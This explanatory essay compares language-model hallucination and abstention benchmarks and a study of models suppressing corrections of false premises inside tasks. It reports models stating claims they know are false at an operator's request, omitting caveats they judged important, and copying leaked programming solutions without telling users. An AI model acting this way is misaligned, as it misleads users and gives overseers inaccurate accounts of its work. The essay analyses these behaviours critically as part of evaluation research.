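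After Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the model scored 79 per cent for accuracy at its highest setting, the best of any model. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent, followed by the small LFM3-1.7B at 8 per cent. These results come from version 1.1 of the test, so part of the rise in accuracy from 67 to 79 per cent may reflect changes in the test.

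Neither figure is enough to show which model is more reliable. Fable 5.2 got 79 per cent of the questions right, so its net score must be between 58, if it answered all the others wrongly, and 79, if it declined them all. A model with a 4 per cent hallucination rate would need to get about 60 per cent of the questions right to reach a net score of 58.

Models' knowledge has improved a great deal. When Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience in late 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, had a net score of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Models have not always improved as much at declining questions they cannot answer. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article from June 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the test for accuracy but fifteenth for avoiding hallucination.

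A similar pattern appears on 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's own set of obscure questions. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, the model got 60.1 per cent right and was unsure about 12.9 per cent, which leaves 27 per cent wrong. On the questions it couldn't answer correctly, it guessed about twice as often as it declined. But a higher hallucination rate does not always mean more errors. If a model goes from 40 right, 30 wrong and 30 declined to 79 right, 14 wrong and 7 declined, its hallucination rate rises from 50 to 67 per cent while its wrong answers fall by more than half.

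Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor, Mythos 5, on the public part of AA-Omniscience. Mythos 5.1 declined less often, and its additional answers were split roughly equally between right and wrong. Its net score was 0.57 (57 on Artificial Analysis's scale), slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. The two models performed about equally well if a wrong answer is as bad as a right answer is good, but Mythos 5 did better if a wrong answer is three times as bad.

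The three grades also do not account for how confidently a model states its answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports many cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. If such an answer is wrong, the model loses one point, the same as for a wrong answer it described as a guess, even though the confident answer is far more likely to mislead the user.

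### When the task gets in the way

A false premise often reaches a model in a task rather than a question. Suppose a museum employee asks for two sentences for a leaflet about how Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, and wants only the finished text. The model may write them even if it can correctly state what the prize was for.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, measured how often this happens. They collected 300 false statements from 21 subject areas and presented each to a model both on its own and as part of a task. The task added background, a description of the required output, and an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments. Another language model judged whether each response corrected the statement or complied with the task.

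The suppression rate is the share of statements a model corrected in isolation but went along with in a task. It excludes errors the model did not correct in isolation.

| Model | Corrected in isolation | Corrected in a task | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% |
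| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

Greater knowledge did not keep a model from suppressing corrections. GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B corrected the same share of statements presented in isolation, but GPT-5.1 suppressed nearly twice as many of those corrections.

The rates in the table probably overstate the risk from any single request. Chen and colleagues tried up to ten versions of the task for each statement, and the median number of attempts before a model first complied ranged from 1 to 4. This suggests that one compliant response was enough for a statement to count as suppressed. If so, each rate is the share of statements for which at least one of up to ten routine requests prevented a correction.

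In the models' defence, they followed instructions. Someone who asks for no extra comments has some claim to get none, and the headline rates do not separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of the task. But the museum employee wanted to keep chatter out of the leaflet and would presumably still want to know about the mistake. A good assistant could supply the requested text along with a one-line warning, or write two accurate sentences instead.

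The result complicates Li and colleagues' finding with US-Tuning. They made models better at abstaining by training them to follow instructions more closely, but their prompts included an instruction to abstain. When the instructions favor answering instead, following them more closely may keep a model from making a correction.

### Where the correction gets lost

Chen and colleagues studied 134 false statements that Qwen3.5 9B had corrected when they appeared alone but accepted when they were part of a task. They examined the model's internals to find out whether the task stopped it from noticing the error or only from mentioning it.

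The model's internal states at the words of the false statement were almost identical in both conditions, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means that two states point in the same direction). The perplexity of those words, which measures how improbable the model rates them, was also similar, with a correlation of 0.96 between the conditions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model registers the error in both conditions.

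They found a difference in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier words. A model processes text in a series of layers. In the early layers, attention to the false statement was only about 0.6 times as strong when the statement was part of a task as when it appeared alone. In the middle layers, the model's internal states for correcting and complying became clearly distinct. In the later layers, attention to the statement within a task rose to more than twice the level for the statement alone, but by then the model was already set to comply.

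The evidence that the model noticed the error is weaker than the numbers make it look. The same words will produce similar internal states whether or not the model is judging their truth, and signs of surprise may reflect unusual wording rather than falsehood. The model's ability to correct all 134 statements in isolation is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the model had the knowledge, not that it used it during the task.

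An experiment on the model's internal state gives more direct support. The team calculated the average difference between the states in the two conditions and added it to a middle layer as the model generated text. Ferrando and colleagues had similarly added a direction to make a model refuse.

The change raised Qwen's correction rate from 0 to 58.2 per cent. The model evidently had the information it needed and could use it during a task. However, the two conditions also differed in whether the model had a task, so the change may partly act as an instruction to ignore the task.

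A second method needs no example pairs. It finds the words that receive much more attention in late layers than in early ones and strengthens their representation in the final layer. These words tend to be those of the false statement. Chen and colleagues report that it was the only method that preserved or improved reasoning in both models they tried, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A higher correction rate is not enough to recommend either method. Wang and colleagues' results on false challenges are a reason to test whether the altered model also starts to dispute true statements.

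Developers have since replaced several of the models in this study, but Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 show that a newer model can have a related fault. Anthropic used MASK, a test that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to state something else. Across 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 contradicted its beliefs more often than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The regression came from cases where the operator used the system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, to request false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, the model identified the claim as false but complied, partly because it judged the request "low-harm".

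Anthropic also used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal states into ordinary words, to look for thoughts that the model did not express. In some transcripts, the model appeared to consider a caveat important but left it out of the response. The team looked mainly at an early version of the model and at transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so the finding does not show how common such omissions are.

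### Two error rates for one model

AA-Omniscience includes only questions with answers, while Anthropic's false-premise test uses questions with false premises. A tester has to give the same model both kinds of question to learn whether it can tell them apart.

Suppose a model invents answers to 70 of 100 false-premise questions and needlessly declines 1 of 100 answerable ones. It can distinguish the two kinds to some extent, since it avoids inventing answers to 30 false-premise questions but declines only one answerable question. Because it so rarely declines answerable questions, it could be considerably more cautious. A model that invented 10 answers and declined 40 answerable questions would need to be less cautious.

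System cards rarely allow this comparison, although they often use the term "over-refusal". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely over-refused benign requests, but that measure covers requests a model might wrongly consider harmful. A model could do very well on it and still answer "I don't know" to questions it could have answered.

### Leaving out the source

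Closed-book tests also don't measure how a model credits its sources. Anthropic tested one form of this by checking whether Claude would tell the user where its solution to a programming task came from. The solutions had been left where Claude could find them, for example in a newer release of the same software or in an earlier change that someone had reversed.

Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without disclosing it 70.1 per cent of the time. The rate was higher for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and lower for Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. However, the sample was too small to establish that Mythos 5.1 was really worse than the last three.

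Training models to cite would not necessarily correct this. ALCE-style rewards check whether a cited passage supports a sentence, and the prompts tell the model to cite. Here the model had to infer, without being told, that the user would want to know about a source. A copied solution may also pass all the software's tests, so a reward based on those tests would give the model full marks whether or not it disclosed the copying.

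### Why a score cannot be traced to a training method

Anthropic states that it trains Claude to recognise the limits of its knowledge and describes honesty about false premises as part of honesty training. Its Opus 4.5 card names RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the judgements that people supply in RLHF. The card does not describe the examples, the rewards or the penalty for a wrong answer. The September 2026 card mentions only post-training and fine-tuning intended to align the model with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have.

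The lower abstention rate of Mythos 5.1 could have several causes. Anthropic may have changed the reward for abstaining, or the model may have learned more facts and become more confident in general. Training for other tasks could also have lowered the rate as a side effect, as right-or-wrong rewards did in Shi and colleagues' experiment with maths problems. Comparing two released models cannot show which of these causes contributed.

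How often a model declines to answer can change without further training. When Anthropic let Opus 4.5 reason at length before answering, the model declined fewer questions on AA-Omniscience and on SimpleQA Verified, another set of factual questions, but not on 100Q-Hard.

Some scores may combine answers from more than one model. Fable 5.2's results on AA-Omniscience are labeled "Default Fallback". In Fable 5.1, a fallback meant that a different Claude model took over the conversation when a safety filter blocked a request. If a filter blocked any requests during the test, some of the answers and abstentions credited to Fable 5.2 came from a model with different training.
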